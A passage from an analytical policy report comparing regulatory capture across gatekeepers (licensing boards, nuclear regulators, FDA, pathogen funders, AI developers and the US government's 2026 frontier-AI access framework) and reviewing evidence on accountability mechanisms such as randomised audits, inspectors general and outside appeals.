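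The Act's main threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. This is a crude measure, since a model below the threshold can be dangerous and one above it can be harmless. But a developer can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed it and, if so, can argue to the Commission that the model does not pose the risks the law is meant to address.

Published powers do not guarantee good access. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give independent evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. The European powers are also narrower in purpose than the American framework, since they let officials check a model but not choose which hospitals or security firms receive it first. They could not have restored ENISA's access in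 June, because the right to evaluate a model does not include using it to defend networks, and an American export order can remove the model from Europe altogether.

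## What the cases share and where they differ

Complaints about the White House's AI framework resemble complaints about much older gatekeepers. The table compares all eight cases. Its entries for the two AI cases include suspicions because most of the evidence dates from 2026 and does not yet establish a lasting shift.

| Case | Who controls access | Who gained from the drift | Error that grew | How it came to light | What changed afterwards |
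|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing boards | Practising members of the occupation | Established practitioners | False refusal of outsiders, false approval of colleagues | A federal competition case, a researcher at hearings | Many boards need state supervision to keep antitrust immunity; practitioners kept most seats |
| Japan's reactors | NISA, inside the promoting ministry | Utilities, and officials who had approved the plants | False approval | The 2011 accident and a parliamentary inquiry | A separate regulator, new standards for old reactors |
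| US reactors | Atomic Energy Commission, then the NRC | Reactor owners at first; perhaps the White House since 2025 | False approval at times, probably false refusal at others | Public hearings, an inspector general, developers' complaints | Licensing split from promotion in 1975; rules under revision since 2025 |
| Government secrets | Officials who classify documents | The agencies | False refusal | Lawsuits, old documents, an appeals panel | The panel can overrule agencies, but slowly |
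| Medicines | FDA | The agency's reputation, sometimes drug companies | False refusal after 1962, some false approvals later | Comparisons with Britain, injured patients, staff complaints | Faster reviews, industry fees, deadlines |
| Dangerous pathogens | Funding agencies, chiefly NIH | Possibly funders and their grantees | Probably false approval, then false refusal of low-risk work | Two bird flu papers, a leaked letter, audits | A funding ban and plans for a single review body |
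| AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Possibly the companies and their customers | Some false refusals, suspected selective access | A system card, users' complaints | A visible limit on AI research, published access levels |
| US government and AI | White House, Commerce Department, NSA | Possibly favoured companies and the agencies | Probably false refusal in June 2026, suspected selective access | Company announcements, press reports | Export controls lifted; framework still secret |

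Outsiders usually learned of the problem from an accident, a lawsuit, an audit or a leak. But Anthropic itself disclosed its hidden limit on AI research.

None of the usual explanations for such drift accounts for all eight cases. These are a dual mandate, funding from the parties the gatekeeper oversees, staff moving between the two, an information monopoly, and secrecy.

### Dual mandates

Five of the gatekeepers had a dual mandate or something close to it, at least for a time. The Atomic Energy Commission, Japan's economy ministry and NIH all promoted the activity they restricted. AI companies created a similar conflict for themselves by selling the models they restrict. The US government wants its armed forces to adopt frontier AI quickly and also influences who else may use the technology. Critics of the two nuclear agencies and NIH mainly complained of leniency, as one would expect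 when a gatekeeper also wants the reactor built or the experiment done.

Dental licensing boards have no duty to promote dentistry, and the FDA has no duty to sell drugs. Most officials who classify documents have no second mission either, although the NSA had one when it resisted strong encryption.

The United States and Japan both separated nuclear regulation from promotion. Twenty-six years after the U.S. split, NRC staff let a company's costs delay the inspection at Davis-Besse. Japan's new authority has refused to let a reactor restart, but Japan also rewrote its safety standards and had just suffered a disaster, so the refusal can't be attributed to separation alone. A dual mandate probably makes leniency more likely, but removing it is not enough to prevent leniency.

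### Who pays

Many gatekeepers are also funded by those they oversee, but this explains less about capture. Licensing boards, the NRC and the FDA all rely on such fees, yet their income hardly depends on whether they approve a particular application. The fees have other effects, such as the FDA's review deadlines. NIH instead funds the scientists it oversees, and officials who classify documents collect no fees.

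AI companies do have income that depends on who gets access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the developers' own access lists often included major enterprise customers. As with Glasswing's launch partners, their inclusion alone does not show favouritism.

### The revolving door

In the eight cases, the revolving door is more often suspected than proven to be a cause of capture, as with Curtis Wright's move from the FDA to Purdue Pharma. Dentists on a licensing board can be captured without changing jobs because they keep practicing while they serve.

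Many people move between government and the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials who went to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It also profiles former technology executives in the Trump administration. These lists don't show that the moves changed anyone's decisions.

Statistical studies can test for that by comparing officials who leave with officials who stay. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million US patent applications to the examiners who judged them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from a favourite firm. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to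 firms that later hired them, or roughly 9 to 12 extra patents per hundred applications. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the inventions were weaker.

An examiner might approve a firm's patents and later apply for a job there because they admire its work. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms in the same postcode as the eventual employer, where the examiner might also have hoped to work. Those firms received 6.2–11% more patents too. The favour to future employers was largest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, which admiration alone would not explain. No explicit bargain is needed, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying a possible employer.

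Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, behaved differently. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 of them in 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. Lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28% more in damages than those who joined one at the median, and they were more likely to have charged the chief executive personally. Such firms probably pay for skill, which a government lawyer can demonstrate by bringing strong cases.

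The exceptions were lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many SEC alumni, who had been softer on some measures. deHaan and colleagues also could not see the cases that lawyers chose not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

Bank regulators show a similar pattern. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 career histories from a networking website. They found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators earned those jobs by going easy on banks. They call this evidence somewhat naive, because it tracks whole agencies and could miss favours by individual regulators.

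The patent and SEC results are compatible. A patent examiner's decision directly benefits the firm that may hire the examiner. The SEC study measured how tough lawyers were with defendants in general, and a defence firm can admire toughness towards other firms' clients. Licences, permits and access to AI models are more like patents, because an official approves or refuses a named applicant. But the patent effect may be unusually large, because busy supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, while many people review a drug or a reactor.

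Officials can also bring loyalties from industry. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes a study of more than 250 SEC accountants who checked companies' financial reports. Teams flagged errors 32% of the time when no member had worked for the company's auditor, but only 16–19% of the time when one had. The bias faded after three to five years, and Sara Toynbee, one of the researchers, suspects it is unconscious.

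*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies a rule that limits what highly paid federal officials may do in the year after they leave. In 35 agencies, including NIH, unusually many salaries sat just below the level that triggers the rule. About 31% of the regulators in these agencies seem to have held their pay down, giving up around $11,000 each. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2013, salaries bunched this way only after the exemption ended. This is good evidence that officials think about outside jobs while still in office. The 35 agencies also issued fewer and lighter rules, but they differ from other agencies in many ways, so the prospect of outside jobs may not be the reason.

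A stricter official isn't necessarily serving the public. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that agency heads who had worked in the private sector both before and after office enforced rules more strictly than their peers. They also oversaw more complex rules, which make a former official's knowledge more valuable to employers. The revolving door could therefore produce false refusals as well as false approvals, depending on what the next employer wants.

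### Missing facts and hidden decisions

At Davis-Besse and Hamaoka, the operators had facts that the regulators needed, and misled them. NIH may have had a similar problem when it relied on EcoHealth's assurances about the Wuhan experiments. But an information monopoly does not explain why Japan ordered no tsunami defences, since its officials knew by 2006 that a flood could cut all power at Fukushima. It also does not explain why the FDA approved aducanumab, since the agency had the results of both trials.

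Gatekeepers can hold the monopoly themselves, as the Air Force did with its accident report and AI companies do with their refusals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a version of this problem in the June order on AI, which gives the NSA's director authority over both the classified standard and the final decision on which models meet it. As a result, no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

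Secrecy better explains why bad decisions last than why officials make them. The families did not see the Air Force's accident report for about half a century. Anthropic changed its hidden research limit within two days of disclosing it, because the affected researchers understood the problem and complained loudly.

Disclosure is much less effective when nobody pays attention. Licensing boards operate under public statutes, yet dentists still control North Carolina's dental board. Companies that want early access to AI models do pay close attention. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says trusted-partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But these companies can hardly contest a refusal without published criteria.

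### Why some gatekeepers become lenient and others strict

Blame and credit, the two pressures in the first section's model, predict which way a gatekeeper drifts better than any of the five causes does. Gatekeepers refuse too much when they mostly fear blame and approve too much when they escape it.

Reactor regulators can escape blame for a long time because accidents are rare. Suppose a country has 50 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. An official who serves for five years has about a 2.5% chance of seeing such an accident. If lax supervision makes the reactors ten times as dangerous, the chance rises to only 22%, so the official will most likely leave office before an accident happens. By contrast, a harmful drug can injure thousands of people within a few years, while the official who approved it is still at the FDA. An official who declassifies the wrong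 document may face blame within days.

An explanation that fits every case deserves some suspicion, because blame and credit are easy to assign after the fact. Changes within one agency are better evidence. The FDA became stricter after thalidomide and created faster routes to approval after AIDS patients blamed it for delays. The NRC is loosening its rules now that the White House gives it credit for licensing reactors. New penalties for failing to report risky pathogen research will probably make scientists more cautious.

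Selective access also requires a reason to treat two equally risky applicants differently, such as competition with one of them. Fear of blame can have a similar effect without any favouritism. When the government partly reopened Mythos 5 in June, more than 100 organisations got access, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to a Reuters source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). This group is larger and more varied than the security firms DW described. Large companies run important systems, but they are also safe choices for an official, who would find it much harder to explain a mistake about an unknown two-person testing firm.

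### The missing successes

These eight gatekeepers attracted attention because something went wrong or people feared it would. Few people investigate an agency that makes sound decisions for 30 years, so a list of famous failures can make a feature they share look like a cause.

The eight cases can show that a cause is not necessary for capture, as the FDA case does for a dual mandate, but not how much any cause raises the risk, because nobody has counted the gatekeepers that stayed sound. Suppose 20 of 100 gatekeepers were captured, and 16 of those 20 were funded by industry fees. If 64 of the 80 sound gatekeepers were also funded by fees, the capture rate would be 20% both with and without fees.

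Differences in how well the cases were investigated also distort the comparison. Japan's regulators may look worse than others partly because a parliamentary commission could demand their papers, while nobody has similar access to the White House's deliberations on AI. Seven of the eight cases are also largely American.

The cases include some successes, such as Frances Kelsey's resistance to thalidomide and the licensing of midwives. The patent study avoids much of the selection problem by including ordinary examiners and applications, but a wrongly granted patent is much less dangerous than an unsafe reactor.

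### How AI differs

State licensing boards and the FDA act under laws that courts can enforce, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly apply their own rules. Someone Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI, whereas a dentist refused a licence has no competing board to try in the same state. Competition between AI companies may therefore limit false refusals, but it also pressures each company to approve customers that the other would accept.

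AI capabilities also change much faster than the institutions that control them. NAIIC could document about 18 years of delay by Japan's regulators, but Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5 in 63 days. A lasting shift is hard to demonstrate when the model, the safeguards and the rules change within a few months. A short delay can also do more damage than in other fields. A good drug is still useful if it arrives a year late, but a year's wait for an AI model may outlast the period in which it gives defenders an advantage.

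Refusal also achieves less when people can get a similar capability elsewhere. The government's experience with cryptography is the closest older parallel. Once a developer releases a capable model's weights, no gatekeeper can refuse access to it. Foreign models weaken an American refusal even when they are not open. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks called this "concerning" and argued that other countries would not follow American rules. But one benchmark does not establish that Kimi K3 is equally good at cyberattacks.

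A gatekeeper should accept more risk when harmful applicants have substitutes. In the earlier model, the right threshold was 10% when harmful access did 9 units of harm to the public. If half of the harmful applicants could do the same damage with another model, refusal would prevent only 4.5 units of harm on average, and the threshold would rise to about 18%. This assumes that honest applicants have no good substitute. A hospital may be unable to run an open model safely or unwilling to trust a foreign one, while a criminal is less likely to worry about either. Refusal can still be worthwhile if the open model is months behind and defenders use those months to repair their software.

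## Which accountability mechanisms work

The eight cases are mostly known failures, so they provide little evidence about which safeguards would have prevented them. A better test is to assign a safeguard to some institutions at random and compare them with the rest. Researchers have rarely done this with gatekeepers. The two best experiments concern pollution auditors in India and road builders in Indonesian villages. Neither group resembles a reactor regulator, but both can gain by hiding what they know.

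### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. Under the original system each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

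That system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement with the pollution board's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of these at random to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

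- A random draw decided which auditor a plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

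Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors under that system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms signing up.

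About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the readings of a few extremely dirty plants under the old system are capped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which is a larger cut in air pollution than the paper shows.

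The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is because honest reports changed behaviour where the pollution board was likely to act on them. The board seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

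### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and 473 plants were too few to test each part alone. Bonuses for accuracy are a partial exception because they started a year later. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no such jump at the other plants. That suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

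The parts also seem to depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never re-checked can take the money without doing the work. An auditor who is re-checked but not randomly assigned still hopes the plant will hire the same firm next year. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of taking the readings. A government that copies only one part can't assume it will get the same result.

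The old system was so corrupt that almost any serious reform might have helped. A watchdog that is already fairly honest has less room to improve. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015, using software to pick the auditor. 3ie, which funded the trial, credits unusual local conditions. The courts already supervised pollution control, citizens were protesting, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system did not work, which few industries will say about their own oversight.

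In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random but leave their fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects to giving the official's report priority and notes that nobody has to publish the audits. India has extended random assignment to the whole country without yet guaranteeing the other measures in the package.

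### Auditors and inspectors general

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a similar test on officials who spend public money, using 608 Indonesian villages where local teams were about to build gravel roads with a government grant. After construction, engineers dug samples from each road and checked local prices and wages to estimate its actual cost. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

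Some villages learned before work began that government auditors were certain to examine their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors later read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The share of spending that went missing was about eight percentage points lower in these villages. Some money still went missing, partly because the auditors mostly found faulty paperwork and seldom found proof of theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a form of favouritism the auditors were less likely to catch.

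This is the closest thing to experimental support for inspectors general, who investigate an American agency from within and report to both its head and Congress. The direct evidence consists of individual cases, such as the finding that NRC staff gave weight to FirstEnergy's costs at Davis-Besse. An inspector general can read files that no outsider knows to ask for, but usually cannot reverse a decision. The job is also insecure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate those who had sued.

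Protected dissent, which lets employees object on the record without punishment, is cheaper, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Michael Peck's objection about earthquakes at Diablo Canyon and Akira Ishiwatari's vote on reactor lifetimes both left a useful public record, but neither changed the decision. Nobody can count the employees who stayed silent because they did not trust the protection.

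### A seat for outside interests

Some safeguards against capture also discourage useful cooperation between regulators and firms. In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite use game theory to describe the problem. A regulator and a firm that meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate. An inspector might overlook a small fault, for example, because the firm has always repaired such faults promptly, and both sides avoid a costly fight. But long acquaintance and wide discretion also make capture and corruption easier. Rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or making one agency oversee several industries therefore reduces both capture and cooperation.

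Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship between the regulator and the firm but add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm and have the same power to sue the firm. Under this arrangement, a residents' group at a plant like Davis-Besse could have read the inspection reports, attended the meetings about delaying the shutdown and sued over the delay. A firm that had won over the regulator would also have to win over the group. Rival groups could compete for the seat, so a group that grew too friendly with the firm might lose it.

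They also conclude that some capture is desirable. They use the word more broadly than Carpenter and Moss, to include leniency that helps a firm without harming the public.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. A group that campaigns against reactors may raise more money by opposing every licence than by accepting a safe one. It would then press for false refusals.

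Olken's experiment tested a mild form of outside participation. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell only slightly on average, and the fall could have been due to chance. Villagers did reduce cheating on wages, which affected them personally. They had less reason to spend time checking the quantities of rock and sand, since everyone would share the benefit. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out. Elsewhere village leaders could steer the forms to their supporters.

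Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort when they expect a credible auditor to do the work. If so, outside groups are most useful where official oversight is weak and may add little to the work of a strong inspector.

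The experiment shows that an invitation is a poor substitute for the legal powers that Ayres and Braithwaite propose. It does not settle whether tripartism would work, because none of the villagers had those powers.

### Who supplies evidence in public comments

American agencies already give outsiders a limited say in rulemaking. Before issuing most rules, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Critics worry about *information capture*, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match.

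In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this. They gathered 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out comments under two pages and copies from mass campaigns. They then used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited.

Companies supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Companies mostly cited websites, a category that can include anything from blog posts to technical reports.

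Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 organisations, 5% of those that Tran and colleagues could compare, made 55% of these citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. An agency worried about one-sided evidence should therefore check who wrote the sources cited in comments from every sector.

These results weaken the claim that AI companies capture agencies through public comments alone. But the study did not measure whether the evidence changed any rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies had not changed the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.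 Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule from lawsuits.

Comments are also no help when officials settle a policy in private meetings, as they did with the White House's AI framework.

### Published reasons and outside appeal

If a gatekeeper publishes its criteria and reasons, outsiders can compare similar cases and notice when a friend gets easier treatment than a stranger. Some evidence suggests that publication also puts pressure on the gatekeeper. Since 2017, the Indian state of Maharashtra has published one-to-five-star ratings of large plants, based on government emissions tests. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, publishing a plant's rating made the regulator more likely to send the plant a notice with legal force.

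Publishing the criteria and reasons for decisions fails when the criteria are vague, as with the rule that required officials to refer pathogen projects only if danger was "reasonably anticipated". It also fails when the reasons are boilerplate that could justify any decision.

An appeal gives the final decision to someone who did not make the original one. The best evidence that this matters is that the appeals panel for classified documents usually overrules the agency at least in part, though its cases are not typical. Its rulings are also slow.

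An appeals system open only to applicants will catch mistaken refusals but miss most mistaken approvals. A company that loses a licence will appeal, but patients won't appeal against the approval of a drug they have never heard of. The active supervision that the Supreme Court expects for licensing boards could catch both kinds of error, provided the state actually appoints a supervisor.

Many American legal scholars have used the theory of capture to argue that judges should review agencies and legislatures more aggressively. Elhauge, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review*, questions whether the theory supports that conclusion even if it is accurate. The doubt is reasonable, because evidence that an agency is biased doesn't show that a court would do better, and interest groups with the money to lobby can usually also afford to litigate.

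### Separation, funding, waiting periods and expiry dates

Governments use these four remedies widely, and the evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests.

Separating promotion from control means that officials who license reactors no longer have a duty to promote them. The evidence comes from comparing countries before and after a reform, but reforms like Japan's change other things at the same time, which makes the effect of separation hard to isolate. Politicians can also restore the pressure to approve reactors, as the White House has at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. And a regulator with no stake in the activity may become too cautious, so separation can lead it to refuse safe projects instead of approving unsafe ones.

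Funding can be independent even when the audited company pays. Under Gujarat's statewide scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. The plants' power to hire and fire auditors had corrupted the old audits. Public funding does not remove that kind of power if a minister can cut the budget of a watchdog that reports unwelcome findings.

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for a company they oversaw for some time after they leave office. Patent examiners did favours for future employers, which shows that the problem is real, but the study of those favours did not test a waiting period. Officials can also get around such rules, as some in Washington seem to have done by keeping their own pay down. A long ban may discourage skilled people from taking the job. Reiss (2012) adds that close contact with industry can help regulators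 avoid unintended consequences, and that whether it serves the public in a given case is an empirical question.

An expiry date makes a licence, rule or agency lapse unless somebody renews it, so the people who want to keep it must make their case again. An expiry date works only if renewal can really be refused. Gujarat's auditors had to be recertified every two years and falsified readings anyway. Renewal can also give industry an opening to bargain, as it does with the FDA's fee law.

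### Ranking the mechanisms

The order below reflects how strong the evidence is that each mechanism works.

| | Mechanism | Best evidence | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent funding, with random assignment and re-checks | Randomised trial, 473 plants | Governments copy only one part |
| 2 | Inspectors general and similar auditors | Randomised trial of government audits, 608 villages | Dismissal; misconduct changes form |
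| 3 | Outside appeal | Records of overturned decisions | Delay; few challenges to false approvals |
| 4 | Published criteria and reasons | A pilot in Maharashtra | Vague criteria, boilerplate reasons |
| 5 | A seat for outside interests | The village trial, with little effect on average | Local elites; the group's own interests |
| 6 | Separating promotion from control | Before-and-after comparisons | Political pressure returns |
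| 7 | Protected dissent | Individual cases | Fear; managers overrule the objection |
| 8 | Cooling-off periods | Proof of the problem, not of the remedy | Exceptions and evasion |
| 9 | Expiry dates | Almost none | Renewal becomes routine |

A mechanism's low rank mostly means that nobody has tested it well. Separation may well prevent more harm than audits do, but no country will assign its nuclear regulators at random to test this. The mechanisms also depend on each other. An auditor or appeals panel has little to review if the gatekeeper never recorded its reasons, so written reasons are worth requiring even though the direct evidence for them is modest.

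### Who oversees the overseers

Every watchdog on this list can be captured too. Gujarat's auditors were watchdogs, and the plants they audited had captured them. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Anyone added to check the re-checkers could also be captured.

Olken's results are somewhat reassuring because more audits led village officials to spend road money more honestly, even in a country with widespread corruption. If the government's auditors had simply taken bribes, the extra audits would have moved money from the officials to the auditors without improving the roads.

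The most important factor is whether the watchdogs depend on the same people. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of winning over any one watchdog. If two watchdogs are independent, its chance of winning over both is 9%. If both owe their jobs to the same minister, and the company has the minister's support, the second adds no protection. Gujarat's re-checkers came from colleges that never audited these plants, so they had no business with them to lose. Courts, legislatures, auditors and outside groups can check one another in the same way, without a single authority at the top that everyone has to trust.

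### The cost of another check

The other objection is that each check slows decisions and gives someone else a chance to refuse, which is a serious problem when every reviewer has a veto. Suppose three reviewers must all approve an applicant, and each independently turns down 10% of the sound ones. Together they refuse 27% of sound applicants. If each would also independently approve 30% of the dangerous applicants, about 3% of those get past all three. That trade is worth making when applicants want access to a pathogen that could start a pandemic, but probably not when they want a hairdresser's licence.

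Adding more inspections of the same kind can also be poor value. The Gujarat researchers ran a separate trial of extra government inspections, and in their grant report, reposted on Grantome, they describe the resulting improvements as costly. Officials had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

Checks that come after a decision avoid much of this delay. Gujarat's re-checks covered a fifth of readings and delayed no reports. A gatekeeper could likewise decide at its normal speed while an outside reviewer examined a random sample of its files, though the review would come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

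The sample should include refusals. If reviewers examine only approvals, officials will learn that they face no consequences for needless refusals, as FDA officials once learned from Congress.

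## Designing accountable access to frontier AI

Audits, appeals and published reasons can restrain a gatekeeper, but someone still has to decide who gets access to a restricted AI model. The main proposals are to leave that decision with developers, require developers to hold a government licence, let private overseers compete to certify developers, or add outside assessors to the existing federal scheme.

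Proposals often start from the principle that access should narrow as models become more dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, would let anyone use weak models anonymously, ask users of stronger ones to register, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes.

### Companies deciding under published rules

OpenAI argues that objective criteria let it avoid arbitrary choices. A developer also knows its own model best and can respond to misuse at once.

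A valuable customer has the best chance of capturing this design. OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its Daybreak programme. But it also considers how far an applicant could strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and staff may see that potential more readily in a large customer than in a stranger. Individuals cannot apply for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, but OpenAI says some may get access as an exception. Favouritism would be especially hard to detect in these exceptions because they have no application process.

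OpenAI also judges complaints about its own decisions. In 2026 it found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual users affected, apologised and told them to reapply. Its support staff cannot overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the original approval or the later refusal was the mistake.

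### A government licence

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early case for considering government licences. A developer would need permission to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one, since thieves could steal a model before release. They compared this with drug approval and would reserve it for the most dangerous AI work. A licensing body can stop a dangerous release instead of only fining a developer after it breaks the rules. But the licence would cover developers, so it would affect who may use a model only if it set conditions on access.

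The group, which included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, anticipated capture. A regulator with too few experts would depend on what companies told it, and even a well-staffed one could strengthen the leading companies. The group's proposed remedies include hiring specialists, involving many interest groups, rotating officials between posts, making them wait before joining a company they regulated, and helping smaller developers with the cost of compliance. These are sensible, though the evidence for waiting periods, at least, is thin.

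Besides AI companies, likely captors include other industries and professions. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry could all lobby a single regulator to protect their work from AI, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check its output. North Carolina's dentists tried to protect their teeth-whitening business in a similar way. Ball would leave such disputes to elected legislators. A statute could also reduce the risk of capture by limiting the licensing body to severe harms such as major cyberattacks, which would give these professions little reason to lobby it.

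### Competing private overseers

Ball's alternative builds on a paper by Gillian Hadfield, who also contributed to the licensing proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, people injured by a user's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects competition to hold down the cost of compliance and encourage new methods of oversight, including some that use AI.

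Competition also gives a developer a reason to choose the most lenient overseer, just as Gujarat's factories had a reason to choose lenient auditors. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of an overseer that ignores violations, and every developer it certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lax overseer saves a developer $50 million a year and that losing the protection would cost it $1 billion. The threat works only if the developer expects the chance of revocation to be above 5% a year. Serious accidents may be rarer than that, and officials might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

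Ball also suggests making overseers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from it. He concedes that corruption or excessive caution could still undermine the scheme. Another weakness is that, while the commission can punish an overseer for leniency, nobody is penalized when a developer denies access to a sound applicant, unless the overseer's standards also cover refusals.

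### Outside assessors for the federal scheme

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the framework that Trump's June order created but changing who checks it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for testing frontier models. The civilian standards agency, NIST, would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

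The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. That would be an improvement because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims now rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

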